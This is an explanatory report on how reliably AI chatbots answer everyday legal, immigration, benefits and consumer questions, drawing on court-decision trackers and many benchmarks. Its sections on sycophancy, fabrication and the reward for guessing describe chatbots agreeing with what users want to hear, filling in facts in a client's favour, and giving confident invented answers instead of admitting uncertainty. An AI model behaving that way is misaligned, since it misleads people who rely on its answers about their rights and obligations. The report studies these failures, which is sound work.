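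The invented schoolchildren in Perez-Castillo's brief show how this could happen. The judges blamed the lawyers for the invention in their legal argument, but the same sentence in an applicant's personal statement would look like the applicant's own lie. Even a small contradiction can be serious in an asylum case, where the applicant may have little evidence beyond their own testimony. The petition in *Lnu* mainly concerned an immigration judge's finding that the applicants were not credible.

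None of the people in these cases is known to have been removed from a country or banned from getting a visa because of a chatbot's advice. The way immigration systems work makes this a danger, but there is still no well-documented example. Some cases may never have become public. A refusal letter explains why an application failed, for example because the applicant's job was not on the required list, but it would rarely mention where the applicant got the idea that it was.

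### What the count of court decisions includes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the best-known list of court decisions about false AI-generated material. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases on the worldwide list involve litigants in person, people who represent themselves, and that more than 800 decisions involved licensed lawyers. The most recent precise figures are for the United States, where Vaquill AI counted 885 litigants in person among 1,492 entries (59%) in data downloaded on 12 October 2026. Lawyers appeared in 587 (39%), and most of the rest involved experts, judges or prosecutors.

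A separate British collection has a similar balance. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to litigants in person and 18 to lawyers; the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. The Upper Tribunal, where Rahman appeared, accounts for 16 entries, and employment tribunals account for 24.

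These shares do not mean that litigants in person are more likely than lawyers to file invented cases, because nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI. Detection rates may also differ, since a judge might check an odd citation more closely when it comes from someone with no legal training.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists only decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing. The court must normally have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on false AI-generated content, but the list includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. Most entries concern fake citations, although invented arguments and other false material also count.

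The database includes warnings and orders asking a party to explain a filing, so an entry does not always mean that someone was punished. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, found financial penalties in 97 of 524 US entries from 2025. Courts seem to fine litigants who represent themselves only occasionally. Bloomberg Government, using the same database, reported at least 24 such cases in the United States since the second half of 2023.

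Courts' treatment of these litigants varies a good deal. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a 2023 case from Maine, the court dismissed a litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's fees and costs. An Australian court dismissed an appeal by a litigant named Nash, who had cited nonexistent authorities, but imposed no penalty. It found no merit in the appeal, which would probably have failed even with real citations. The Seventh Circuit also chose not to penalise a self-represented litigant who had included a few nonexistent quotations, a decision it mentioned when it fined Salah.

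The number of new cases may now be falling. Langham, writing in July for the Maryland bar association, expected the sharp rise to continue unless lawyers changed their habits. Robert's later figures show 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth. But the fourth quarter was little more than half over at the time, and Charlotin may still find decisions from the earlier ones. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

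Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered". Lee is more worried. When he first wrote about the subject in February 2025, he knew of only two or three British cases and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. Both views can be right, because a few thousand decisions are a tiny part of the work of courts worldwide, but a single invented case can waste a hearing or end a barrister's career.

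Legal answers could still be unsafe even if fake citations became less common. Hicks points to tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded arguments unnecessarily on their client's behalf, or relied on real decisions that courts had since set aside. A judge can find that a case does not exist by searching for it, but a poor choice of arguments is much harder to attribute to AI and would often fall outside Charlotin's definition.

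The database also misses nearly everything that happens before a case reaches court. It would not include Oxford's two visa enquiries or the Sussex tenant's eight unusable claims. A visa officer's refusal is not a court decision, and many people never appeal one. The database does not include anyone who dropped a good claim because a chatbot said it was hopeless.

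## Why chatbots get rules wrong

The wrong answers that travellers and litigants received had different causes. A model may have learned a rule that has since changed, found an unreliable web page or applied another country's law. Other errors occur because the user leaves out a fact or gets one wrong. A remedy for one cause may not fix another. Web search can correct an old visa fee, for example, but it won't help if the user hasn't said which passport they hold.

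### Outdated training data

A model that relies only on its training data will miss any rule change after its training cutoff, the date when that data ends. It can also miss a change made shortly before the cutoff, because many older web pages state the old rule and only a few state the new one.

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested whether AI models apply the right version of German statutes. They used an AI model to draft 312 questions whose answers depended on which version of a law applied, and experts validated them. In one, a landlord ends a tenancy in February 2025, and the tenant, who cannot find another home, objects by email. The landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. That was true until 1 January 2025, when email became sufficient. A model trained only on the older rule would wrongly treat the objection as invalid. Without search,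 GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did very badly on questions about legal changes after their training cutoffs.

But the newest rule is not always the right one. In another question, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time, but a change that August would have allowed it. More recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, often applied current law to past events, and web search showed the same bias. Working out when the events happened and then giving the model only the statutes in force on that date helped most.

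Most travellers ask about a future trip, so their main risk is an answer based on an outdated rule. Someone disputing a past eviction or visa refusal can also get an answer based on a newer rule that doesn't apply to their case.

### Weak or misread web sources

An assistant that searches the web can only be as accurate as the pages it finds. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. They drew the questions from BBC stories published the same day in six languages, so the chatbots had to search for many of the answers. The questions were about news rather than law, but chatbots face a similar problem when asked about a visa rule that changed that morning.

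Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%. In a one-day check without answer options, scores were 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average.

Search caused most of the mistakes. In 38.8% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot found nothing useful, and in another 32.7% it found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English-language sources said 10–12%, and chatbots gave that figure instead. Chatbots misread a correct page in only 3.3% of errors. In another 1.5%, they dropped a qualifier, such as whether a measure was proposed or already in force, a distinction that would matter a great deal in law. These percentages are approximate because three AI judges sorted the errors, and all three agreed on only about half of them.

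A traveller might get the same kind of error if they asked about a business trip and the assistant found a page about tourist visas. The linked page would support the answer, so the traveller would have to notice that it was about the wrong kind of visa. The presence of links is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 cited a web page in 97.8% of its responses but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and ranked third.

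Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site when answering Hindi questions. The researchers ran the tests from American servers, which may have exaggerated this. Still, a traveller could have the same problem if a country publishes its entry rules only in its own language and the assistant relies on an English travel blog instead.

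*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents led a model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Official text can also cause errors, because legislatures often publish a change as an instruction to replace certain words in an earlier act. In other research the paper cites, models had to work out the resulting text, and they got it exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

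### Blending jurisdictions

Different countries use the same words for different rules. Many countries have "unemployment insurance", but much of the English text about it concerns the United States, so a model may give American rules when the user has not named a country.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, in English and Chinese, without naming a country. With no further instruction, the American-made models answered 29.2% of the English prompts with US rules. Most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers asked for a single answer, 74.5% of all English responses used US rules, and 53.3% of Chinese responses used China's.

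A user who asks for a short, direct answer may therefore make this error more likely. It particularly affects migrants, who may ask in their first language about the country they now live in. However, the prompts were brief phrases such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and real users often give more clues. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the user's location or state which country an answer covers.

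Sometimes naming the country is not specific enough, because local rules can decide questions about planning or traffic. For this reason, *Place Matters* (2025) named cities when it compared legal answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

Naming the place helps a great deal, but models can still mix up places when a conversation involves several. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

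When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 98.3% of the time. When the models had to match conclusions to all three jurisdictions, GPT-5.6's accuracy fell to 43.7% and Claude's to 86.9%. Giving models relevant legal texts produced only limited gains in answers that were both correct and properly sourced.

The high scores are inflated because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three AI models agreed on its answer. The low scores are harder to explain, since two of those models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their successors failed more than half of the matching questions. Part of the drop may come from the format of the task, but someone comparing the law in two countries would still do better to ask a chatbot about each country separately.

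### Failing to ask for a missing fact

A visa adviser would normally ask for a client's nationality before answering, but a chatbot may assume whichever nationality seems likely and answer at once. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) suggests why a missing fact is hard to detect. An ambiguous question contains its competing meanings, which a chatbot can detect. "Do I need a visa for Canada?" is clear, and nothing in its wording shows that the user's nationality is missing. If the chatbot assumes a British passport at the start, every later answer may rest on that assumption, and the user may never see it.

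In an early test, described in *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) built a tool that helped tenants in Missouri find out whether they qualified for free legal help. In one case the model asked which city the tenant lived in. This was the right question, because tenants at risk of eviction in Kansas City qualified even before their landlord went to court.

The researchers also simulated 11 conversations in which a tenant revealed information a little at a time. An experienced legal aid lawyer judged that the tool missed useful follow-up questions in seven of them (63%). The lawyer still gave it full marks for overall satisfaction, which suggests that a conversation can seem helpful even when it skips something important. The test used GPT-4 Turbo and a single rater, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

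Newer models still miss many of the questions a lawyer would ask. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models by having them interview simulated clients in 461 cases drawn from Chinese and American court records. Legal experts listed the questions each case called for. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.576 out of 1 for asking them, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.355. The models did worse when clients were reluctant to talk or deferred to the lawyer, as anxious people with no legal training might. AI models graded the interviews, but human experts agreed with 95.5% of the grading decisions in a sample.

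The instructions a model receives also affect whether it asks for missing information. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil disputes, required models to ask a clarifying question because they might otherwise go straight to predicting a verdict. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues tested ways of detecting when a model lacked the information to answer, but concluded that most of the remaining difficulty lay in how models used the user's reply.

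### Answering only the literal question

The chatbot answer that Mery Caldass reported about Puerto Rico was true, but it left out the ESTA. A plain "no" is a likely reply to a yes-or-no question, even when the user needs more information.

Answers can also leave out items when the user does ask for a list. *ImmigrationQA* (2026) tested a small model trained on US immigration law by asking which rights an official notice had to explain. The three rights were to rebut the allegations, to have a lawyer at no expense to the government, and to request a hearing before an immigration judge. The model mentioned the lawyer and the hearing but omitted the right to rebut. It also left out the words about expense, so a reader might have expected the government to pay for the lawyer. The model was much smaller than those behind the main assistants, so this example illustrates the error but doesn't show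 how common it is.

*Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) marks an answer wrong if it misses a critical requirement. This standard is also fair for travel advice, because an airline will not let someone board if they are missing a required document.

The risk of a mistake grows with the number of requirements an answer must cover. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer must cover six: the visa, travel authorisation, passport validity, transit rules, onward ticket and proof of funds. If the chatbot has a 97% chance of getting each one right, and the errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.97⁶, or about 83%. About one traveller in six would receive at least one mistake. With ten requirements, the chance of a fully correct answer would fall to about 74%.

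Real errors are probably not independent. An assistant that relies on an outdated page may get several conditions wrong at once, which would concentrate the mistakes in fewer answers. In the six-condition example, the chance of a fully correct answer would be 97% if the mistakes always occurred together, and at least 82% however they were related.

### Accepting a false premise

A chatbot may accept a false premise in a question and explain a right that does not exist. For example, many people in England believe that couples who live together long enough become "common-law" spouses, and one of them might ask what share of the house a common-law wife gets after ten years. English law recognises no such status, and a good answer would start by saying so. Web search may not help if the system searches for the user's mistaken version and finds pages that seem to fit it.

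Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that people without lawyers often ask questions based on mistaken beliefs about the law. They consider a chatbot building on such a belief the most worrying outcome and probably the most likely one, though they did not measure how often it happens.

Suzgun and colleagues tested whether four of their six chatbots would notice a false detail in a question about the news. They based the questions on real stories and changed one detail in each. In one story, the Center for Progressive Reform said that the White House had begun or completed 53% of a set of policies. The altered question named the Heritage Foundation instead. The answer options included both 53% and "Insufficient information to answer".

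On ordinary questions these four chatbots scored between 88% and 96%. On 100 altered questions each, their scores ranged from 70% to 19%:

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude often flagged that something was wrong but still chose a wrong answer. Grok sometimes found the correct facts without pointing out the mistake. A warning is useful even when the final answer is wrong, because it gives users a reason to check their own assumption.

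The researchers designed these questions to mislead, used only English and covered only four days of news, so the scores do not measure how often chatbots fail when ordinary users make mistakes. Legal misconceptions may also be easier to catch than altered news. Many web pages explain that common-law marriage does not exist in England, while nobody has yet corrected a false detail about this morning's news. An unusual misunderstanding about a little-known visa would be more like the altered news. Which? also built a mistake into one of its own test questions, which assumed the wrong annual allowance for ISAs (British tax-free savings accounts).

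### Agreeing with what the user wants to hear

Users can steer an answer by how they phrase a question, even when every fact they give is correct. A tenant who asks "How do I prove my landlord broke the law?" is already assuming that the landlord did. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. As a result, assistants tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

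Zhang and colleagues describe a dispute over performance pay in which the client believed the employer had underpaid wages. Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the relevant facts, and the conversation supported everything in its final memo. But it adopted the client's theory without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus, and it addressed none of the legal issues the experts had listed.

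In another case, a client said an online report had violated their rights but gave evasive answers about it. Kimi K2.6 filled in the missing facts in the client's favour. For example, it treated the report as fabricated, although nobody had established that.

This error is hard to notice because a client would probably have been pleased with either memo. It may also explain why the tenant at the Sussex housing clinic expected more than she was likely to get under the law.

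### Fabrication and the reward for guessing

A model trained on thousands of legal citations can write a convincing new one even if the case doesn't exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training.

In the first stage, the model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns it can learn, but others, such as the birthday of someone who is not famous, are arbitrary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this stage. This assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often its statements are true. Visa fees and case numbers are much like birthdays, since a model can't use a general pattern to work out whether a country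 charges $50 or $60.

A model may also replace a little-known legal fact with a famous one. The model in *ImmigrationQA* gave the date of the fall of Saigon when asked for the end date of the Vietnam hostilities under US immigration regulations. The regulations use a different date, and that date can affect a person's immigration status.

Errors are not inevitable, because a model could respond "I don't know". The second stage, in which developers refine their models and compare them on standard tests, discourages that response. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

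Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. Guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever it has any chance of being right. This is true even of guessing a person's birthday at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, and penalise mistakes accordingly. A correct answer would still earn one point and an abstention zero, but a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score from answering would then be:

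*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so it should abstain. At 95%, answering scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, so it should answer. At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

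A high confidence threshold suits visa questions because a wrong "no visa needed" can make a traveller miss a flight, whereas checking with the embassy takes a few minutes. But the penalty for wrong answers works only if the model can judge its own confidence accurately, and an assistant that said "I don't know" too often would be useless.

The argument also does not show how much of today's fabrication comes from test scoring. In their own training, developers can reward models for declining to answer, even if public tests do not. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which competes on such tests, so it may suit them to blame the scoring. But the arithmetic is sound, and it explains why a model might guess even when it could have expressed doubt.

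### What web search and newer models change

Search helps most when the model's information is old or missing. Turning it off lowered the chatbots' scores by 31 to 46 percentage points on Suzgun and colleagues' US and Canadian news questions. Search should also reduce fabrication, since an assistant that has found the official fee does not need to guess. But Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing conclusive. For recent changes in German law, Prior and colleagues found that search helped inconsistently, while supplying the correct dated version of the statute helped substantially.

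Newer models are much better at applying a rule when they are given its text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave leading models the UK's English-language requirement for immigration applicants and the facts of 43 cases. The models got all 43 right. The researchers work for Aethis, a company with a competing product, so they had little reason to overstate the chatbots' accuracy.

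The researchers also tested invented rules with exceptions to exceptions, which real transit rules often have. Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong in March 2026 but only one in April, under the same model name. Before that improvement, the researchers had tried to fix the errors by adding instructions. These cut the number of eligible applicants the model rejected from seven to four, but made it approve 20 who did not qualify.

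A current model will usually apply an entry rule correctly if it has the right text and all the facts, but travellers rarely supply either. The model may find the text by searching, but only the user can supply the missing facts, and GPT-5.5's score in the simulated interviews shows that even a strong model often fails to ask for them. Even with search and better reasoning, models do not reliably correct a false premise, resist a user's preferred conclusion or mention a requirement the user did not ask about.

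Some improvements may even have drawbacks. Lou and Shin cite 2025 research by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. Developers may have reduced that effect since, but a model that scores higher on legal exams is not necessarily better at detecting when it has too little information about the person asking.

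## How often answers to the public's questions are right

In tests from 2025 and 2026, chatbots scored from about 15% to nearly 90% on everyday questions about law, consumer rights and public services. The scores vary partly because the chatbots differ, and partly because the testers asked different kinds of questions and marked the answers differently. None of the scores is simply the share of answers that were right.

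### Consumer rights, money and travel

In September 2025 Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Researchers used a clean browser and a UK internet address each time. Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so there were 228 answers in all.

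| Tool | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% |
| Gemini | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 64% |
| Meta AI | 55% |

The experts rated each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which includes clear warnings and advice to consult a professional. Which? combined these ratings into one score, so ChatGPT's 64% does not mean that 36% of its answers were false. Which? does not explain how it weighted the ratings. If they counted equally, a tool that scored 80% on the first four criteria and zero on ethical responsibility would get 64% overall, but so would a far more dangerous tool that scored 40% on accuracy and 70% on everything else.

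The order of the top four means little, since only three points separate them and each tool answered each question only once. Google's AI Overviews may also have had an advantage. Which? scaled up their score from the 28 questions they answered, and these may have been easier than the 12 they did not answer.

Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is delayed or cancelled, and Meta AI got both the timings and the amounts of delay compensation wrong. According to Laughlin in *Can you trust AI?*, Which?'s fuller account of the test, all the tools suggested that an airline owes compensation only if the disruption was its fault, which could deter passengers from making valid claims. In fact, an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and it may still owe money if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time.

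ChatGPT also said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, the European states that share a common visa policy. Which? marked this as an error because only travellers who need a visa must have insurance. It added that UK residents do not need a visa, which confuses residence with nationality. British citizens are exempt, but an Indian citizen who lives in Leeds needs a visa and therefore insurance.

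Answers to legal questions often overlooked differences between the parts of the UK. Those from ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews missed that only some broadband companies have signed a voluntary code on guaranteed speeds. Two of the three also claimed that customers could leave any contract without a penalty if their broadband was slow. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who did a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract.

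Each topic also included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. One asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake, which could have led a user to break tax rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it, and the tool with the worst overall score was among these three. Perplexity came first overall, but on another question it and ChatGPT both linked to tax-refund companies known for high fees, as well as to the free government service.

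None of the companies' published replies disputed a particular error. Google said Gemini recommends that users consult professionals on legal, medical and financial matters, although Laughlin was surprised by how rarely the tools did so on legal and financial questions. Microsoft pointed to Copilot's linked citations, but in one travel answer Copilot cited Which? and then did not follow its advice. OpenAI said its latest default model, GPT-5, was its most accurate yet. Meta did not comment, and Perplexity gave no substantive reply. All these companies have since released newer models, so the scores describe the tools as they were in late 2025.

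### Government services

A much larger British test came from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit focused on data use. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website. They had an AI model use these pages to write 22,066 questions and answers in the style of online forum posts. Each question came from an imaginary person with a particular age, education, income and region.

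The collection contains 22,000 questions. In this first round, most of the 11 models answered 7,355 of them, and the four ChatGPT models answered only 500. None of the models used web search.

To mark an answer, a small AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, split it into separate claims and checked each one against the answer based on gov.uk. Suppose the official answer contains *K* facts, and the chatbot makes *N* claims, of which *S* are supported. The score combines two quantities:

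- precision, *P* = *S*/*N*, the share of the chatbot's claims that are supported;
- recall, *R* = *S*/*K*, capped at 1, which is meant to measure how much of the official answer the chatbot covered.

The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For example, if the official answer has five facts and the chatbot makes ten claims, eight of them supported, then *P* is 0.8, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.89.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.81, but its median was 0.96, so at least half its answers were nearly perfect and a minority must have been very poor. As a rough estimate, if good answers scored 0.95 and bad ones zero, about one in seven would have to be bad to produce that average. This split would also produce almost exactly the spread that Majithia and colleagues report. Some of those zeros could be grading failures, but if most were real, users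 would usually get an excellent answer and occasionally a useless one, and would have little to help them tell which they had received.

The Open Data Institute gives examples of bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B said that a parent needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have sent someone to court unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline.

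The models almost never declined to answer. The highest rate was Kimi K2's, at 1.4% of questions. The models' answers were also far longer than gov.uk's, and those from Claude Haiku 4.5 contained about 17 more claims on average than the official versions.

That length casts some doubt on the marking. To average 0.87, Claude must have had at least 77% of its claims marked as supported by a much shorter official answer. Either Claude repeated itself a great deal or the AI judge marked some unsupported claims as supported. Majithia and colleagues had people check 100 outputs and found only minor disagreements, so the judge was probably mostly right, but the scores may be a little high.

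The formula also handles omissions badly, because recall counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover. Suppose the official answer to a travel question has five facts, including that the traveller needs an ETA. A chatbot that makes five supported claims about the other four facts gets full marks, even though its answer would fail someone about to fly.

### Legal problems at school

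A readable answer can still do harm. *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, from the legal non-profit Georgia Appleseed, begins with a mother whose son was suspended from elementary school for ten days for fighting. ChatGPT told her that the school had probably broken federal law by failing to test him for a learning disability, and drafted a letter threatening legal action. But she had never asked for an evaluation, and nothing she described required the school to offer one. She called Georgia Appleseed before sending the letter, and her son returned to school the following week.

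The organisation then ran a small test in 2026. It gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four detailed scenarios based on real conversations with parents, including the suspension and a foster child's difficulty enrolling at a new school. With the chatbots' identities hidden, a staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model scored the 12 answers on legal accuracy, practical usefulness, referrals to lawyers, plain language, caveats and risk of harm.

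Claude scored 31.27 out of 40 (about 78%), Gemini 28.79 (72%) and ChatGPT 26.81 (67%). The chatbots scored 4.42 out of 5 for plain language. But at least one rater flagged five of the 12 answers as potentially harmful, meaning that a parent who followed them could miss a deadline, give up a right or weaken her position. Three of those answers came from ChatGPT, one from Claude and one from Gemini.

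The chatbots' answers were reasonably good on federal education law but rarely cited Georgia's statutes, and none of the chatbots consistently told parents to contact a lawyer. In the scenario based on the mother's case, one chatbot again inferred a disability from a few remarks about behaviour and built a legal strategy on it.

Twelve answers are too few to rank the chatbots or estimate a rate of harm. Georgia Appleseed also has its own chatbot, Seedmore, which supplied the conversations behind the scenarios. The organisation considers referral to a lawyer part of every correct answer, which is reasonable for a legal aid group, but other testers might not deduct marks for leaving it out. The harm flags are still the most useful part of the study, because few other testers consider what would happen to someone who followed the answer.

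### Food benefits in fifty states

The most detailed test concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. Like travel entry rules, SNAP rules change often and vary from place to place, so a family can qualify in one state but not in another.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models and has also compared them with lawyers, first published its *Public Benefits Bench* on 9 June 2026. The benchmark has 459 scenarios covering every state. SNAP policy experts validated a checklist for each one, with about seven criteria on average. The published scores come from 230 of these scenarios.

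Vals AI tested 13 models under four conditions. In the plain condition, the model answered one question in a single reply, using only its training. In the second, it could also search the web. In the third, it could converse with a client, played by GPT-5.5, and ask for missing facts. In the fourth, it could do both. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then checked the response against the experts' criteria.

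| Model | Plain | Conversation | Web search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.4% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 52.9% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.6% | 33.9% | 36.1% | 49.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 42.9% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 56.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model with little initial knowledge of SNAP, more than doubled its score with both kinds of help. Claude Fable 5 gained about eight points. Web search lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, both on its own and when added to a conversation. Vals AI does not explain why, but of the 12 models whose searches it counted, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast searched least, and they were the only two whose scores fell or barely rose with search alone. However, Kimi K2.6 ran 45 searches per question in the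 final condition and still met only 53.4% of the criteria.

The percentages measure how many checklist criteria the responses met, not how many questions were answered correctly. Vals AI itself misread them when it wrote that beneficiaries "still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time". A model could score 71% by meeting five of seven criteria on every question, never giving a complete answer, or by meeting every criterion on 71% of questions and none on the rest. The figures do not show which of these Claude Fable 5 resembles more.

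A response can fail some criteria without harming a client who follows its advice, as one sample conversation shows. The client asked how long leftover benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri after eligibility ends. States can cancel unused benefits either 274 days after issuing them or after 274 days without activity on the account. The model explained both options, said it could not find out which one Missouri used, and advised the client to plan for the stricter one. Missouri does use the stricter one, so a client who followed the advice would have lost nothing. The response met three of five criteria and scored 60%. Vals AI does not identify the two it failed, but one probably required stating Missouri's rule.

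The AI judge is another source of error. It agreed with human experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria. In most of the disagreements, the judge marked a criterion as failed when the expert had passed it, so true scores may be slightly higher.

### The October update

Vals AI has since retired the June version on the grounds that performance had "saturated", an odd description of a test on which the best score was 72%. Its successor, version 1.1, listed 50 models by 12 October 2026. Vals AI ran the newer models only with search and conversation together:

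| Model | Score with both |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.3% |

The best score rose by about five points in four months, but a higher version number did not always mean a higher score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored well below Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol below GPT-5.6 Sol.

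Vals AI also published new scores for 12 of the original models under all four conditions, and some are very different. Claude Opus 4.8's plain score fell from 53.1% to 36.6%, while its score with both kinds of help rose from 62.1% to 68.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's plain score fell from 22.6% to 15.2%, the lowest in either version. Across the 12 models, the gain from conversation alone rose from 7.6 points in June to 24.5 in the update, while the gain from search alone fell from 6.9 points to 4.5.

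Vals AI does not explain the change, but it almost certainly comes from how the test was run or marked, because both versions have the same models and the same number of scenarios and criteria. Anyone who quotes a figure for the value of follow-up questions should therefore say which version it comes from. In both versions, conversation helped at least as much as search on average, and the two together helped most. Search lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score both times.

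Even the best condition is easier for chatbots than ordinary use. The simulated client had the relevant facts ready and answered follow-up questions accurately, which a worried person may not do. The leading models also took a long time. Claude Opus 5 averaged 30 minutes per question and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 48, not counting the client's turns. A free chatbot that replies in ten seconds does much less work, so the accuracy of its answers may be closer to the plain scores.

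The test also provides little evidence about immigration, because only six of the 230 questions concerned citizenship and immigration status. Models met 51.7% of the criteria on those six in the October version. Vals AI acknowledges that it needs more questions on the topic.

### Right once and right every time

These tests don't measure whether a chatbot that answers a question correctly would do so again the next day, or if someone worded the question differently. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this for simple tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts in groups of four closely related versions and gave them to 18 models several times. In one prompt, the models see a picture of coffee mugs and have to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them.

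The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on repeated tries and on all the versions in a group. They reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to do the tasks but did not do them every time.

A traveller who asks one question mainly needs the first kind of accuracy, but a family with four different passports needs the second, as does a travel agency that answers the same question for hundreds of clients. In that situation, a model with 97% accuracy could be more trouble than people would expect from that figure, because its mistakes would be too scattered for staff to learn where they occur.

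Smaller, faster models were much less consistent. Among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart, the lowest consistency score was 18.6%. This matters to the public because companies often use cheaper models for free services.

The figures do not apply directly to visa questions. None of the tasks tested knowledge of entry rules, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also built each group around a prompt that at least one model had already failed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for typical questions. However, the tasks are easy and their answers do not change, so there is no obvious reason to expect a model that is inconsistent at counting mugs to be more consistent about transit rules.

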